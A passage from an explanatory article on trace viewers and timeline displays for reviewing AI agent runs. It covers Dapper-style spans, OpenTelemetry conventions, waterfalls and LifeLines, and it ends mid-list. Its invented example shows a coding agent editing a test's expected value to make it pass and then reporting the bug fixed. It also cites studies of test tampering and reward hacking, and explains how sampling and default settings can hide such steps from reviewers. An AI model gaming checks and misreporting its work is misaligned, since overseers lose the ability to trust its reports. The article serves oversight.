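# Event-Sequence Visualization and Trace Viewers for Reviewing AI Agent Runs

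## What an agent run leaves behind for a reviewer

Event-sequence visualization means drawing time-ordered records, such as a patient's treatments or a customer's visits to a website, so that a person can see order, timing and repetition without reading every entry. A trace viewer is software that displays a trace, the structured record of a single run or request. Now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, reviewers need such displays to find out what an agent did and whether anything went wrong.

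### The agent and its log

Anthropic's guide *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use while it works on a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a decision from a person. It consists of the model, tools (such as a web browser or a file editor), the environment in which it runs, and a harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final answer.

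*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes the run of a software-writing agent as a cycle of four steps: the agent program sends a prompt to a language model, the model responds, the program runs the tool requested in the response, and the tool returns its output. A typical run repeats this cycle dozens of times. Its log therefore contains the user's instruction, every model call (a prompt and its response), every tool call with its arguments, and every result. Many agents also write a running commentary between actions and a report at the end (*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 2026).

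File changes are easier to miss. Coding agents usually work on a local copy of the code and transfer their changes only if they consider the run successful, so the user never sees the intermediate edits unless someone records them separately. Some entries also contain others, because an agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling logs step by step, gives the example of a coordinator that delegated sub-questions to two workers. Only the run's outcome was labelled, so there was no label on the coordinator's question or on the answer that one worker returned after four search cycles.

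Researchers often call the whole record a trajectory. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares it to the execution trace that programmers inspect when they debug ordinary software. The comparison is imperfect because the model writes part of the log about its own work. Its commentary and final report can be wrong, whereas test results come from the test program, whatever the model was trying to do.

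### An example run

In this invented run, a coding agent is told to make a failing test pass in a small billing program, billing.py. The test, in test_billing.py, compares the program's output with an expected value.

| Step | Event | Start (s) | Duration (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | Read billing.py | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | Model call | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | Run tests: fail | 51 | 90 |
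| 5 | Sub-agent searches documentation | 141 | 180 |
| 6 | Model call | 321 | 40 |
| 7 | Edit billing.py | 361 | 1 |
| 8 | Run tests: fail | 362 | 90 |
| 9 | Model call | 452 | 25 |
| 10 | Edit test_billing.py, changing the expected value | 477 | 1 |
| 11 | Run tests: pass | 478 | 90 |
| 12 | Model call: writes a report saying the bug is fixed | 568 | 32 |

The agent's repair at step 7 did not work, and at step 10 the agent changed the answer that the test expects. This change satisfies the wording of the instruction but defeats its purpose. Step 10 is the anomalous step, meaning any step that departs from the instruction, the normal procedure or comparable runs. A reviewer who reads only the last two steps sees a passing test and a report of success.

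Some real agents change the tests, expected outputs or other material that decides whether their work is correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists this behaviour as "test-oracle tampering", and *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) treats it as a form of reward hacking, in which an agent passes the checks without completing the task.

An edit to a test does not prove cheating, however, because the test may be wrong. The coding experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave the agent five tests for each task, one of which contradicted the written specification. The agent was told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and the experimenters counted an edit to that file as cheating. They also checked whether the agent's closing report mentioned the contradiction and whether it claimed that every test had passed. A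 reviewer of the billing run likewise needs to see the instruction, the edit and the report, which are far apart in the log.

### Why reading from top to bottom fails

A log of twelve steps fits on a page, but real logs can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with twelve researchers and research engineers whose agents worked for anywhere from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. They took between half an hour and more than two hours to make sense of a finished run, and all twelve had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had set a sample size to 20 instead of 2,000. Another found that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.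 Such interviews probably understate the problem, since people can't report errors they never found.

A log is hard to review partly because it is long and partly because its entries are in time order, which doesn't suit many of a reviewer's questions. To compare two findings, a reviewer has to move between distant entries and remember the first while reading the second. The final product doesn't show which directions the agent abandoned, so the reviewer has to search for them in the middle of the log.

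In practice, people do not read the whole log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites interviews with seventeen developers who described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb. As Suh and colleagues point out, asking the agent for a summary helps a reviewer who already knows what to ask, but much of the work is discovering what to ask about. An alternative is to give the raw log to another model. According to *AgentGUI* (2026), frontier models tested on TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark, located only a small fraction of the errors. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that result is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

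Hutter and Pradel compared reading raw logs with using a visual display to review agent runs. Six participants read the log files in a code editor, and another six used a display that arranged the same run as two parallel conversations, with one-sentence summaries and a history of file changes. The two groups scored almost the same on fourteen questions about what the agent had done, 64% and 67%, but the readers of raw logs identified the bug in 2 of 12 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the users of the display. In one of these cases, a tool had reported success although the code had not changed, and the file history made the mismatch easy to spot.

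The study had so few participants that the size of the gap is uncertain. The bugs were also in the agent program, not in the model's behavior, and the written summaries may have helped as much as the layout. Still, the result suggests that a reader can follow a log reasonably well and miss what is wrong with it.

### Events, sequences and variants

The vocabulary for displaying agent runs comes from older work on medical and commercial records. An event is one recorded occurrence with a type and a time. Plaisant and Shneiderman, in *The Diversity of Data and Tasks in Event Analytics*, distinguish point events, which have no duration (buying a product), from interval events, which have a start and an end (taking a medication for three weeks). All twelve steps of the example run are interval events. If the log stored only the time when the agent saved a file, step 10 would be a point event.

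Events can also have attributes, such as a file name or a test outcome. Several events may share one timestamp. This happens in hospitals when staff enter data in batches after the fact, and the true order of events within each batch is lost.

An event sequence is the time-ordered set of events for one patient, order, request or run. The *Survey on Visual Analysis of Event Sequence Data* (2020) defines a subsequence as any stretch of that sequence that preserves the order. A variant is a distinct order of event types that one or more sequences follow. If 900 of 1,000 runs go "read, edit, test" and the rest go "read, test, edit, test", there are two variants.

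The number of variants in a collection depends on how finely someone divides the event types. Plaisant and Shneiderman give the example of an analyst who can keep gentamicin and vancomycin separate or count both as antibiotics. For agent runs, the same choice, made before the review begins, can hide or expose misconduct. If "edit file" is a single type, the example run belongs to the same variant as an honest run in which the agent edits billing.py a second time and the test passes. With separate types for edits to program files and test files, the two runs differ at step 10 and belong to different variants.

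### Position, length and colour

A chart shows data through visual properties, which researchers call channels. Most displays of events use position to show when something happened, length to show how long it lasted, and colour to show its type. In 1984, William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked such channels by how accurately people could read values from them. Position along a common axis came first, followed by position on unaligned axes, length, angle and area, with colour last, according to the summary in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

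In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately 105 participants read visual channels such as position and length, and how well they noticed a mark that differed from the rest. Position measured from a fixed starting point gave the most accurate readings, with length somewhat behind. When twenty marks flashed on a screen for a tenth of a second, participants were best at detecting a difference in area or hue, and only moderately good at detecting one in length. A reviewer can thus compare two durations well by the length of their bars, but may not notice a bar of unusual length as readily as one of unusual colour. Lee and colleagues regard their detection rates as an upper bound. Detection will be worse in a busy log with ten colours, because the participants knew which property to watch and all the other marks were identical.

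Researchers disagree about how well any ranking of visual channels applies to a full display. *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* (2021) had people reproduce two, four or eight values from a chart. It reports that the classic order did not hold, and that factors such as the number of values mattered far more than the channel. Reda and colleagues reject the whole approach, arguing that people mostly look for overall patterns, which depend on the data as much as on the design. The ranking is a reasonable first rule for a designer, but it cannot replace testing the finished display with real reviewers.

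The example run shows a weakness in the rule. On a time axis 1,200 pixels wide, each test run fills 180 pixels, while step 10, the anomalous step, fills two. Length draws attention to slow steps, and step 10 is among the fastest. A separate colour for edits to test files would help, but only if someone had thought to assign it beforehand.

No single picture can show a long run both whole and in detail. *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996) gives the usual solution: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." The overview shows the whole collection, zooming and filtering reduce it to perhaps a few dozen items, and a click opens one of them. In the example run, filtering for file edits leaves two of the twelve steps, and opening the second shows the changed value. The method works well here if the reviewer thinks to filter for edits.

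### The reviewer's questions

Zinat, Sakhamuri and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Level Task Framework for Event Sequence Analysis*, offer a common language for such operations. They derived it from 58 papers on 52 visualization systems, in fields such as health care, marketing and sport. The framework has four levels:

- An objective is the goal of the whole analysis. There are six: anomaly detection, stage progression, pattern exploration, prediction and recommendation, correlation and causality, and cohort comparison.
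- An intent is the purpose of one step in the analysis. The five intents are to augment data, simplify data, configure data, configure the visualization and manage provenance.
- A strategy is a way of carrying out an intent. Simplifying data, for instance, can mean aggregating, summarizing or segmenting it. The framework lists fourteen strategies.
- A technique is a concrete operation, which Zinat and colleagues describe by its action, input, output and criteria.

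The filter for file edits shows how the levels connect. Its objective is to detect anomalies, its intent is to configure data, and its strategy is to include some events and exclude others. Its technique is to query (action) the events of one run (input) for those whose type is "edit file" (criteria), which returns a shorter list (output).

The framework doesn't cover what happens only in the reviewer's head, including noticing that something is odd. It also uses "provenance" to mean the history of the analyst's own work, whereas a provenance graph of an agent run links files and results to the steps that read or produced them. Parts of the framework therefore apply only loosely to agent review, especially to questions about messages or files.

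| Reviewer's question | Objective | Intent: strategy | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| What steps did the run take, and how long did each last? | Anomaly detection | Configure visualization: visualize | Produce a visual representation |
| What happened before and after a key event? | Correlation and causality | Configure visualization: rearrange | Reposition sequences around the event |
| Which agent told another agent what? | Correlation and causality | Augment data: organize | Group sequences by agent |
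| What did the run change, and what did each result depend on? | Correlation and causality | Configure visualization: focus | Select and link components |
| Do independent system logs agree with the agent's log? | Anomaly detection | Augment data: derive | Align sequences in time |
| How does this run differ from another, or one group from another? | Cohort comparison | Augment data: derive | Compute similarity |
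| What do thousands of runs have in common? | Pattern exploration | Simplify data: aggregate | Combine events across sequences |
| Where do runs leave the usual procedure? | Anomaly detection | Simplify data: summarize | Extract common patterns |
| Which single step deserves a closer look? | Anomaly detection | Configure visualization: focus | Highlight marks |

Two more questions are which display suits a given review and whether reviewers who use it catch more errors than those who do not.

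## Recording a run as timed steps and reading it in a trace viewer

The usual way to record an agent run as timed steps comes from distributed tracing, a method engineers developed to find out why large websites were slow. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the tracing system that Google had by then used for more than two years. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, such as advertising, images and spelling, each run by a different team. An engineer who saw that a search was slow often could not tell which service was at fault.

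### Building a trace

The simplest example in the Dapper report has five servers. A user's request reaches server A, which calls B and C. B answers at once, but C needs answers from D and E before it can reply to A. Each server keeps its own log and handles many users at the same time, so someone has to work out which entries belong to the same request. Some earlier systems inferred this from statistical patterns, which required no changes to the programs but a great deal of data. Dapper attaches identifiers to the work instead:

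1. A new request receives a trace identifier, a 64-bit number that is almost certainly unique. Every record made on behalf of that request carries it.
2. Each operation becomes a span, with a name, a start, an end and a span identifier of its own.
3. Each span also stores the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. A span with no parent is the root of the trace.
4. The trace identifier and the current span identifier travel with the work as its "trace context". Dapper copies them to tasks that a program postpones and sends them along with every call to another server.
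5. Each server writes its spans to a local file. Collecting programs fetch the files and store all the spans of one trace together.

Software can then rebuild the tree from the parent identifiers. The request to A is the root, the calls to B and C are its children, and the calls to D and E are children of the call to C. Times recorded on different machines need care because the machines' clocks never agree exactly. Dapper's analysis tools rely on the fact that a server cannot receive a call before the caller has sent it, which limits how far off the server's times can be.

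Google's programmers rarely had to do anything for Dapper to trace their programs, because almost all of them used the same few libraries for communication and scheduling. Dapper lost track of the work where a program used something else, and 73 applications out of thousands needed manual repairs. Agent software is less uniform. According to a November post on OpenTelemetry's *Blog* (2026), each new framework requires finding places to attach the recording code, matching the framework's operations to standard names, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes.

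### Content and sampling

Dapper stored the name of each call but not the data sent with it, because that data could include private information that engineers were not allowed to see. Programmers could annotate a span with timestamped notes or name-value pairs, and 90% of traces contained at least one annotation. Dapper capped the volume of annotations per span to protect users from accidentally logging too much.

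In a test of Dapper on a web-search cluster, tracing every request slowed the average response by 16.3%, whereas tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. The first production version therefore traced one request in 1,024 on average. Dapper sampled again during collection. It converted each trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and discarded the spans whose number was above a threshold. Since all the spans of a trace share one identifier, Dapper kept or discarded each trace as a whole.

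Sigelman and colleagues argue that sampling does little harm on a busy service, where a notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. This reasoning works well for finding delays but poorly for finding misconduct. If an agent tampers with a test in a single run, a system that keeps one trace in 1,024 will almost certainly discard the evidence. The agent would have to tamper with tests in about 710 runs for there to be an even chance that the system kept at least one of those traces.

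Storage is a better reason than speed to sample agent runs. Dapper's spans averaged 426 bytes, and a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes up roughly a thousand times as much. Dapper needed about 0.2 microseconds to create and close a span, which is negligible next to a 20-second model call.

### An agent run as a set of spans

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains a common format for traces and "semantic conventions", which are agreed names for spans and their attributes. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for model calls and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for agents. The example run fits these conventions as follows, with invented agent and tool names.

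| Part of the example run | Span name | Normally recorded, if available | Recorded only by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | invoke_agent coder | Agent name, model, conversation identifier | Instructions, messages |
| Steps 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 | chat, followed by the model's name | Model, token counts, reason the model stopped | Prompt and response |
| Steps 2, 4, 7, 8, 10 and 11 | execute_tool, followed by the tool's name | Tool name, identifier of the tool call | Arguments and result |
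| Step 5 | invoke_agent researcher | Agent name, model, conversation identifier | Instructions, messages |

The span for the whole run is the root, and the twelve steps are its children. The sub-agent's own model calls and searches would be children of step 5. If the user comes back the next day and asks the agent to explain its fix, the new run may have its own trace identifier, but the shared conversation identifier connects the two runs.

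Later versions of the conventions cover more of an agent's structure. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a span for a whole workflow and separate definitions for remote agents and agents that run inside the calling program. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, also lists a "plan" operation, but notes that none of these spans exposes a model's private reasoning.

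The last column of the table matters most to a reviewer. With the default settings, steps 7 and 10 are both one-second spans called "execute_tool edit_file". The names of the two files are in the arguments, which software following the conventions records only if someone has asked for them. The three test runs also look alike, because the conventions' error attribute applies to operations that fail, and a test program that reports a failing test has itself worked correctly. The user's instruction and the agent's final report are missing too. The trace has the right number of steps in the right order, but nobody could tell from it that the agent had cheated.

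OpenTelemetry leaves prompts and results out by default because they are large and often sensitive, and storing them may conflict with privacy rules or with limits on who may see users' data. Developers can keep that default, record the content on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends external storage for production systems that handle large volumes or sensitive data, since the owner can then control access to the content separately. A reviewer needs permission to read both the trace store and the content store. Leaving the content out is hard to defend if an organisation wants to review its agents, unless another log contains it.

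### An unfinished standard

A viewer looks up attributes by name, so it matters whether the names are still changing, and accounts from 2026 conflict. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported on June 22 that the project had stabilized the conventions that month. OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, describes the core attributes for model calls as "Stable / Release Candidate".

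The project's own records are evidence against this. The conventions now have a separate repository, created on May 5 according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), a page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that version 1.42.0 of the main conventions had moved all the generative-AI material there. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now holds only a notice of the move. In June the front page of OpenTelemetry's new repository listed no releases and had "TODO" in place of the schema's address. On August 21, Wang found the conventions still marked "Development", with no official release.

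The monthly summaries that Datadog published up to October don't mention a stable version either. Shah's article also presents the gen_ai.system attribute as part of the new standard, although Greptime shows that version 1.37 had already replaced it. The report of a stable release in June was therefore almost certainly wrong.

As a result, two agents in the same organisation may use different names for the same thing, and a reviewer who filters for one name can miss, without warning, the runs that use another. Some of this inconsistency is deliberate, because OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing recording software to keep producing the old version by default, so that an update does not break anyone's charts, and to offer the new version as an option. A speaker at Observability Summit North America (2026) described adoption of the newer versions as "uneven".

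### The example run as a waterfall

Viewers usually draw a trace as a waterfall, with one row per span and time running from left to right. The rows appear in order of start time, and indentation shows which span is the parent. In the drawing below, each block stands for ten seconds, and a thin line marks a step too short to fill a block.

```
                              0 s                           300 s                    600 s
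    invoke_agent coder        ████████████████████████████████████████████████████████████
 1    chat                    ██
 2    execute_tool read_file    |
 3    chat                      ███
 4    execute_tool run_tests       █████████
 5    invoke_agent researcher               ██████████████████
 6    chat                                                    ████
 7    execute_tool edit_file                                      |
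 8    execute_tool run_tests                                      █████████
 9    chat                                                                 ███
10    execute_tool edit_file                                                  |
11    execute_tool run_tests                                                  █████████
12    chat                                                                             ███
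```

The picture shows that the agent did one thing at a time, since no two steps overlap. The agent ran the tests three times and stopped after the third. The sub-agent's search took up almost a third of the run, so an engineer would look there first if the run had been too slow.

Each bar takes up the same share of the chart's width as its step takes of the total time. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide, each test run gets 150 pixels, the sub-agent's search gets 300, and the edit to the test gets 1.7. The three test runs cover 45% of the chart, while reading billing.py and making both edits together cover 0.5%.

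The bar lengths show an engineer where the delays are and the most time that removing each step could save. Removing step 10 would make the run one second shorter, so a display for improving speed should give it almost no space. But the time a step takes doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does. An agent can delete a file, send an email or change an expected value in a second or less, whereas waiting for tests is slow and usually harmless.

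Longer runs make the problem worse. In a 19-hour run, about the longest that Suh and colleagues heard of, a 90-second test would be 1.3 pixels wide on the same chart, and a one-second edit would be about a seventieth of a pixel wide. To make the edit ten pixels wide, a reviewer would have to zoom in until the chart covered only 100 seconds, and the run would then fill 684 screens.

A viewer can give every span a minimum width so that short steps don't vanish, but the resulting thin mark looks the same as the marks for hundreds of harmless reads and edits. The row for step 10 is more useful, because it is as tall as any other and has a label at the left that would reveal the edit if it included the file name. In a trace with thousands of spans, however, the rows no longer fit on one screen, and the reviewer has to scroll through a list again.

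### What trace viewers offer

Dapper's own interface was made for investigating speed. A user chose a service, a period and a measure such as response time. Dapper then showed a table of the patterns in which requests had moved through Google's systems, followed by a chart of how long requests with one of those patterns had taken. The user could then open an example, perhaps an unusually slow one, and see its spans as nested coloured rectangles under a common time axis. The display showed each call's server time in green and network time in blue.

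Engineers nevertheless used Dapper to find incorrect behaviour as well as slow behaviour. A team that reviewed advertisements discovered that its software was sending some queries to the main database when a copy could have answered them using fewer resources. Others checked whether programs used the required encryption, or whether a program with sensitive data was contacting a system it shouldn't. The names and connections that Dapper recorded were enough for these checks, without the content of the calls. A reviewer could catch the example agent in the same way if the span included the name of the edited file as an attribute.

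The basic display has changed little since then. For *A Qualitative Interview Study of Distributed Tracing Visualisation*, Davidson, Wall and Mace (2023) examined 14 tools, 12 publicly available and two used at the companies where they held interviews. All 14 offered a waterfall view, which the researchers also call a "swimlane" view, though they know of no rigorous justification for its design.

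| Feature for a single trace | Tools that had it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Waterfall view | 14 |
| Expanding and collapsing spans | 12 |
| Marking errors | 10 |
| Searching the trace by service name | 7 |
| Another view of the same trace | 5 |
| Overview of the whole trace | 4 |
| Displaying a trace with missing data | 3 |
| Searching the trace by other attributes | 1 |
| Changing the colours | 0 |
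| History of the user's actions | 0 |
| Full comparison of two traces | 0 |

The other views included a graph of service dependencies in the open-source tool Jaeger and a choice of list, tree or table in SkyWalking. Some counts may be too low, because Davidson and colleagues could not always establish what a commercial product did, and the products have had several years to improve. Even so, the gaps would hinder a reviewer who suspects an agent of tampering and wants to search a trace for "test_billing.py", then give all edits to test files their own colour. Only one of the tools would have allowed the search, and none would have allowed the colouring.

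Newer products add views made for agents. Honeycomb, a commercial monitoring platform, has an Agent Timeline that brings together all the traces and spans of one conversation. It requires three OpenTelemetry attributes: the conversation identifier, the agent's name and the type of operation. Each agent in a group should have a unique name. For the example run, the timeline could show the original task next to a later exchange in which the user asked about the fix, even if the two had separate traces.

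Every span must carry the conversation identifier, but the version of the conventions that OpenTelemetry published before the move does not list it among the attributes of a tool call. That version allows developers to add the identifier, but software that records only the listed attributes may produce tool spans that the timeline cannot assign to a conversation. In the example run, those would include both edits.

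### How practitioners use the displays

Besides examining the tools, Davidson and colleagues interviewed six people at two large internet companies, each with at least five years' experience in distributed tracing. Two were ordinary users of the displays, and the other four built or maintained them. Each person gave two interviews of one to two hours and demonstrated their usual tools in the second.

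All six users started from figures about many traces and opened a single trace only after narrowing down the problem. By then they usually had a hypothesis and wanted to go straight to the span that would confirm or refute it. The viewers were designed for browsing, so users fell back on their web browser's text search. To compare two traces, they opened two windows and looked back and forth. They also found that important details were several clicks away, while the screen was full of data they had learned to ignore.

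The practitioners relied heavily on knowing what was normal. A span of 90 seconds means little to someone who doesn't know whether the operation usually takes 10 seconds or 100. Experienced users remembered what was normal, but newcomers couldn't learn it from the display.

The study is small and did not measure how often participants reached the right answer. They were experts who mostly wanted to know which team to call about a slow or broken service. People reviewing agent runs may find the same displays harder to use, because they often start without a hypothesis.

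### Showing one trace against typical ones

Anand, Stolet and colleagues (2020), in *Aggregate-Driven Trace Visualizations for Performance Debugging*, propose to put the missing knowledge of what is normal into the waterfall itself. Their tool, TraVista, starts with an ordinary waterfall (which they call a Gantt chart) and adds information drawn from all the other traces in the collection:

- A small chart for each type of operation shows how long it took across all traces, with the current trace's value in blue.
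- Vertical lines on the bars mark events within an operation. Rare events are black and common ones are white.
- Lines between the bars show which operation led to which. Rare connections are thin and common ones are thick.
- A strip above each bar shows how busy the machine was at the time, with red for periods above a limit that the user sets.

Users can switch on everything except the small charts as needed. Anand and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a slow request to publish a post, taken from 22,286 traces of a test program that imitates a social network. The cause was a delay in the store that holds users' timelines. The small chart for writing to the timeline showed that this step took much longer than usual, and the two black lines on its bar both marked updates to that store.

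The demonstration is promising, but the cause was known in advance, and a test with real users was planned but not yet done. The comparisons' loading time also grew in proportion to the number of stored traces. Drawing rare connections as thin lines seems odd too, since thin lines are easy to overlook among thick ones.

If a team had a thousand runs of the billing agent and displayed the example run in this way, the small chart of durations would not help, because one second is a normal time for an edit. Marking rare events would help only if the software recorded edits to test files as a separate type and few agents had made one. If tampering were common, this method would miss it, because it measures how unusual an event is, not whether the agent was allowed to do it. Honeycomb was the only product in the 2023 survey that compared a trace with others inside the single-trace view.

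### Faults in the trace

In practice, parts of a trace can go missing. The practitioners Davidson and colleagues interviewed often could not tell whether a strange picture came from bad data or from a fault in the viewer. They sometimes gave up on a trace for that reason, even though the runs that leave damaged data may be the ones in which something went wrong.

A step leaves no span if nobody has added recording code to the tool. OpenTelemetry's guidance is for developers to add this code by hand for tools that automatic recording does not cover. The missing step appears as a gap as wide as its bar would have been. If the second test run were missing from the example, the reviewer would see 150 empty pixels. If the edit to the test were missing, the gap would be 1.7 pixels wide, as hard to see as the bar itself, and step 11 would seem to follow directly from step 9.

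If the messages were recorded, a reviewer can use them to find tool calls that are missing from the trace. When a model requests a tool, its response contains an identifier for that call, and the next prompt contains the result under the same identifier. The reviewer can look for requests that have no matching tool span.

Some spans are missing from a trace only because they haven't arrived yet. Half of Dapper's data arrived within 15 seconds, but at times the slowest 2% took many hours. A reviewer who opens a trace soon after the run may notice missing spans that arrive later.

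Broken parent links change the shape of the tree. Suppose the sub-agent in step 5 runs on another server and the trace context does not reach it. Its spans then carry a new trace identifier, and the viewer lists them as a separate run. The main trace still has a 300-pixel bar for step 5, but nothing underneath it. If the context does arrive but the parent span is lost, the children refer to a span that is missing from the trace. Viewers handle this differently. Four of the 14 tools in the survey could not display a trace with missing data at all, while Sentry highlighted the places where it suspected a loss. Wrong links are harder to notice. Dapper occasionally attributed one event to an unrelated one, and the result looked like any other branch of the tree.

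Truncated content can also look complete. OpenTelemetry allows software to shorten individual messages as long as the structure around them stays valid, so a viewer can open a shortened message without an error. If the agent rewrote all of test_billing.py and the software kept only the beginning, the changed value might be missing from the trace. An empty panel is ambiguous too, because the tool may have returned nothing or the software may not have recorded its output. A viewer could remove most of this doubt by showing the original length of each message and a notice where recording was switched off.

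When the system drops a run through sampling, neither the list of runs nor the remaining traces show that it is missing. Dapper stores the sampling rate with each trace it keeps, so analysts can estimate the total number of requests, but they cannot recover a particular run from that estimate. To find out that a run is missing, a reviewer needs a count or list of runs from another source, such as the system that assigned the tasks.

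## Laying out a long history on a timeline and aligning it on a key event

A waterfall gives every step its own row, so a long run becomes a long list. LifeLines, a design from the University of Maryland, puts all the events for each ongoing matter in a record on one row, so the number of rows depends on the number of matters rather than the number of events.

### One person's record on one screen

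The LifeLines project began in 1994 with a grant from Maryland's juvenile justice department, according to the University of Maryland's *LifeLines for Visualizing Patient Records*. About 600 employees there handled more than 50,000 cases a year with software that spread each young person's record over dozens of text screens. A trainer told Plaisant, Milash and colleagues that the trick was to find the "magic case", the one that happened to hold a lot of information (*LifeLines*, 1996).

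LifeLines puts the whole record on one screen, with time running from left to right. It has four visual elements:

- A band with its own background shade holds one side of the record, which the designers call a facet. The youth records had bands for cases, placements, assigned workers and reviews.
- A horizontal line within a band stands for something that lasts, such as a court case or a stay in detention.
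- An icon marks a point event, such as a review.
- The thickness and colour of a line show its significance or its relation to other lines. In the youth records, a thicker line meant a more serious offence, and a darker one meant that the case had gone further through the system.

The demonstration record describes an invented boy with four cases. His car theft appears as a line of medium thickness that darkens when the case goes to court and again when the court finds him guilty. A later charge of attempted murder is thick but pale because the court has not decided it yet. The band for placements shows that he once attended a drug programme, but the programme's position doesn't show which case led to it. Clicking on the programme highlights the breaking-and-entering case that led to it and the worker responsible.

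Plaisant and colleagues avoided scroll bars in the first view because users forget to scroll or don't realise that part of the picture is hidden. If a record is too large to fit, its lines move closer together and lose their labels, leaving a silhouette in which the user can still select each line. An even larger record shrinks to a coloured shadow that can fit hundreds of lines on a screen. The user can then expand one band, hide some types of event or stretch the time axis.

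About 60 social workers, supervisors and administrators tried a prototype in small groups, and most were enthusiastic. The timelines exposed mistakes that were hard to find in the old tables of dates, such as a case that someone had forgotten to close. A few users worried that the colours and thicknesses could bias the reader. In agent review, a thick red mark on every edit to a test file could similarly lead a reviewer to suspect wrongdoing before reading the edit.

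### LifeLines compared with a table

In *Viewing personal history records*, Alonso, Rose and colleagues (1998) tested the design on 36 participants, who answered questions about personal histories using either a LifeLines picture or a table. Both displays were static, so participants could not zoom or click for details.

Participants using LifeLines answered much faster overall, mainly because they were faster on questions that required them to compare intervals or connect events in different categories. They also remembered significantly more when tested afterwards, and users preferred LifeLines on nine of eleven satisfaction questions. A test of first impressions suggested that LifeLines could reduce some of the biases a table creates.

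The timeline worked less well for precise dates, attributes shown through visual properties, and overlapping events. The final version for the juvenile justice department therefore added zooming, a box showing an event's full label and date when the cursor was over it, and a text list of events at the bottom of the screen. Alonso and colleagues included two of LifeLines' designers, so an independent replication would be more convincing. The pattern is plausible, however, because a timeline helps a reader see which event came first or lasted longer, while exact values are easier to read as text. A reviewer of the billing run would need the text to learn the new expected value.

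### The example run in bands

The drawing below shows the example run without the model calls, with one band for each object the agent touched. Each block stands for ten seconds. R marks a read and E marks an edit. In the band for test results, dark blocks mean the test failed and light blocks mean it passed.

```
                    0 s                           300 s                    600 s
billing.py            R                                 E
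test_billing.py                                                    E
test results             █████████                      █████████   ░░░░░░░░░
outside search                    ██████████████████
```

In the waterfall, the edit to the test was a two-pixel sliver among twelve rows. Here it is the only item in its band, and its icon is the same size as any other edit's. Reading down the picture, a reviewer can see that the test failed, the agent edited the test file, and the test passed, with no change to billing.py in between. That sequence is enough reason to open the edit and read its content, which the picture doesn't show.

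What the timeline shows depends on whether its bands represent tools, agents or objects. If each tool has its own band, the two edits share one, and the timeline doesn't distinguish the repair from the tampering. If each agent has its own band, eleven of the twelve steps are in the main agent's. Bands for tools suit a reviewer who suspects that an agent misused a particular tool, and bands for agents show how the agents divided the work. Bands for objects are the better default for finding out what a run changed.

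They require the software to identify which object each step touched, but OpenTelemetry's default settings leave file names out of the trace. The agent could also change the test through a general command line instead of the editing tool. The software would then have to identify the file from the text of the command, and a mistake would leave the test file's band empty.

### When there are too many bands

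A run that touches 300 files can't have a readable band for each. Medical records have the same problem, and Plaisant and colleagues expected some to need 50 or 100 lines. In *New Ways for Patients to Make Sense of Their Electronic Health Record* (2023), 9 of 14 participants felt overwhelmed by the look of a timeline of their health data, although they appreciated having the dates. These participants were patients, so trained reviewers might cope better.

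*LabVis* (2025) tested the usability of a tool that connects laboratory results with clinical notes, using a realistic patient record with hundreds of entries. It reports that researchers have studied timelines like LifeLines widely but have rarely tried them on realistic amounts of data. Participants liked the quick overview of laboratory results, but found that such overviews were usually not informative enough without the underlying documents.

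Grouping the files reduces the number of bands. The example run could have one band for program files and another for tests, each opening to show individual files. A single band for "project files" would mix the edit to the test with the ordinary edits again. Plaisant, Shneiderman and Mushlin (1998), in *An Information Architecture to Support the Visualization of Personal Histories*, suggest putting a red mark on any summary that contains a severe event. A closed band could then still show a mark for an edit to a file that the agent had no permission to change.

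### Lining up many records on one event

LifeLines shows one patient's record at a time. Its successor, LifeLines2, stacks the records of many patients and lines them up on an event the user chooses. *Aligning Temporal Data by Sentinel Events* (Wang, Plaisant and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of researchers who want to know whether asthma attacks come before or after a patient's first pneumonia. On a calendar axis, the first pneumonias may be years apart, so zooming in on one patient's pneumonia moves the others off the screen.

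LifeLines2 solves this in four steps:

1. The user chooses a type of event. Its first occurrence in each record becomes the sentinel event, which defines time zero for that record.
2. The software subtracts the sentinel's time from all the other times in the record. If the sentinel happened at time *s*, an event at time *t* moves to *t − s*, which is negative for anything that came earlier. All the sentinels now lie on one vertical line.
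3. The user ranks the records by how often another event occurs in them, and filters out those with too few events or without a certain sequence.
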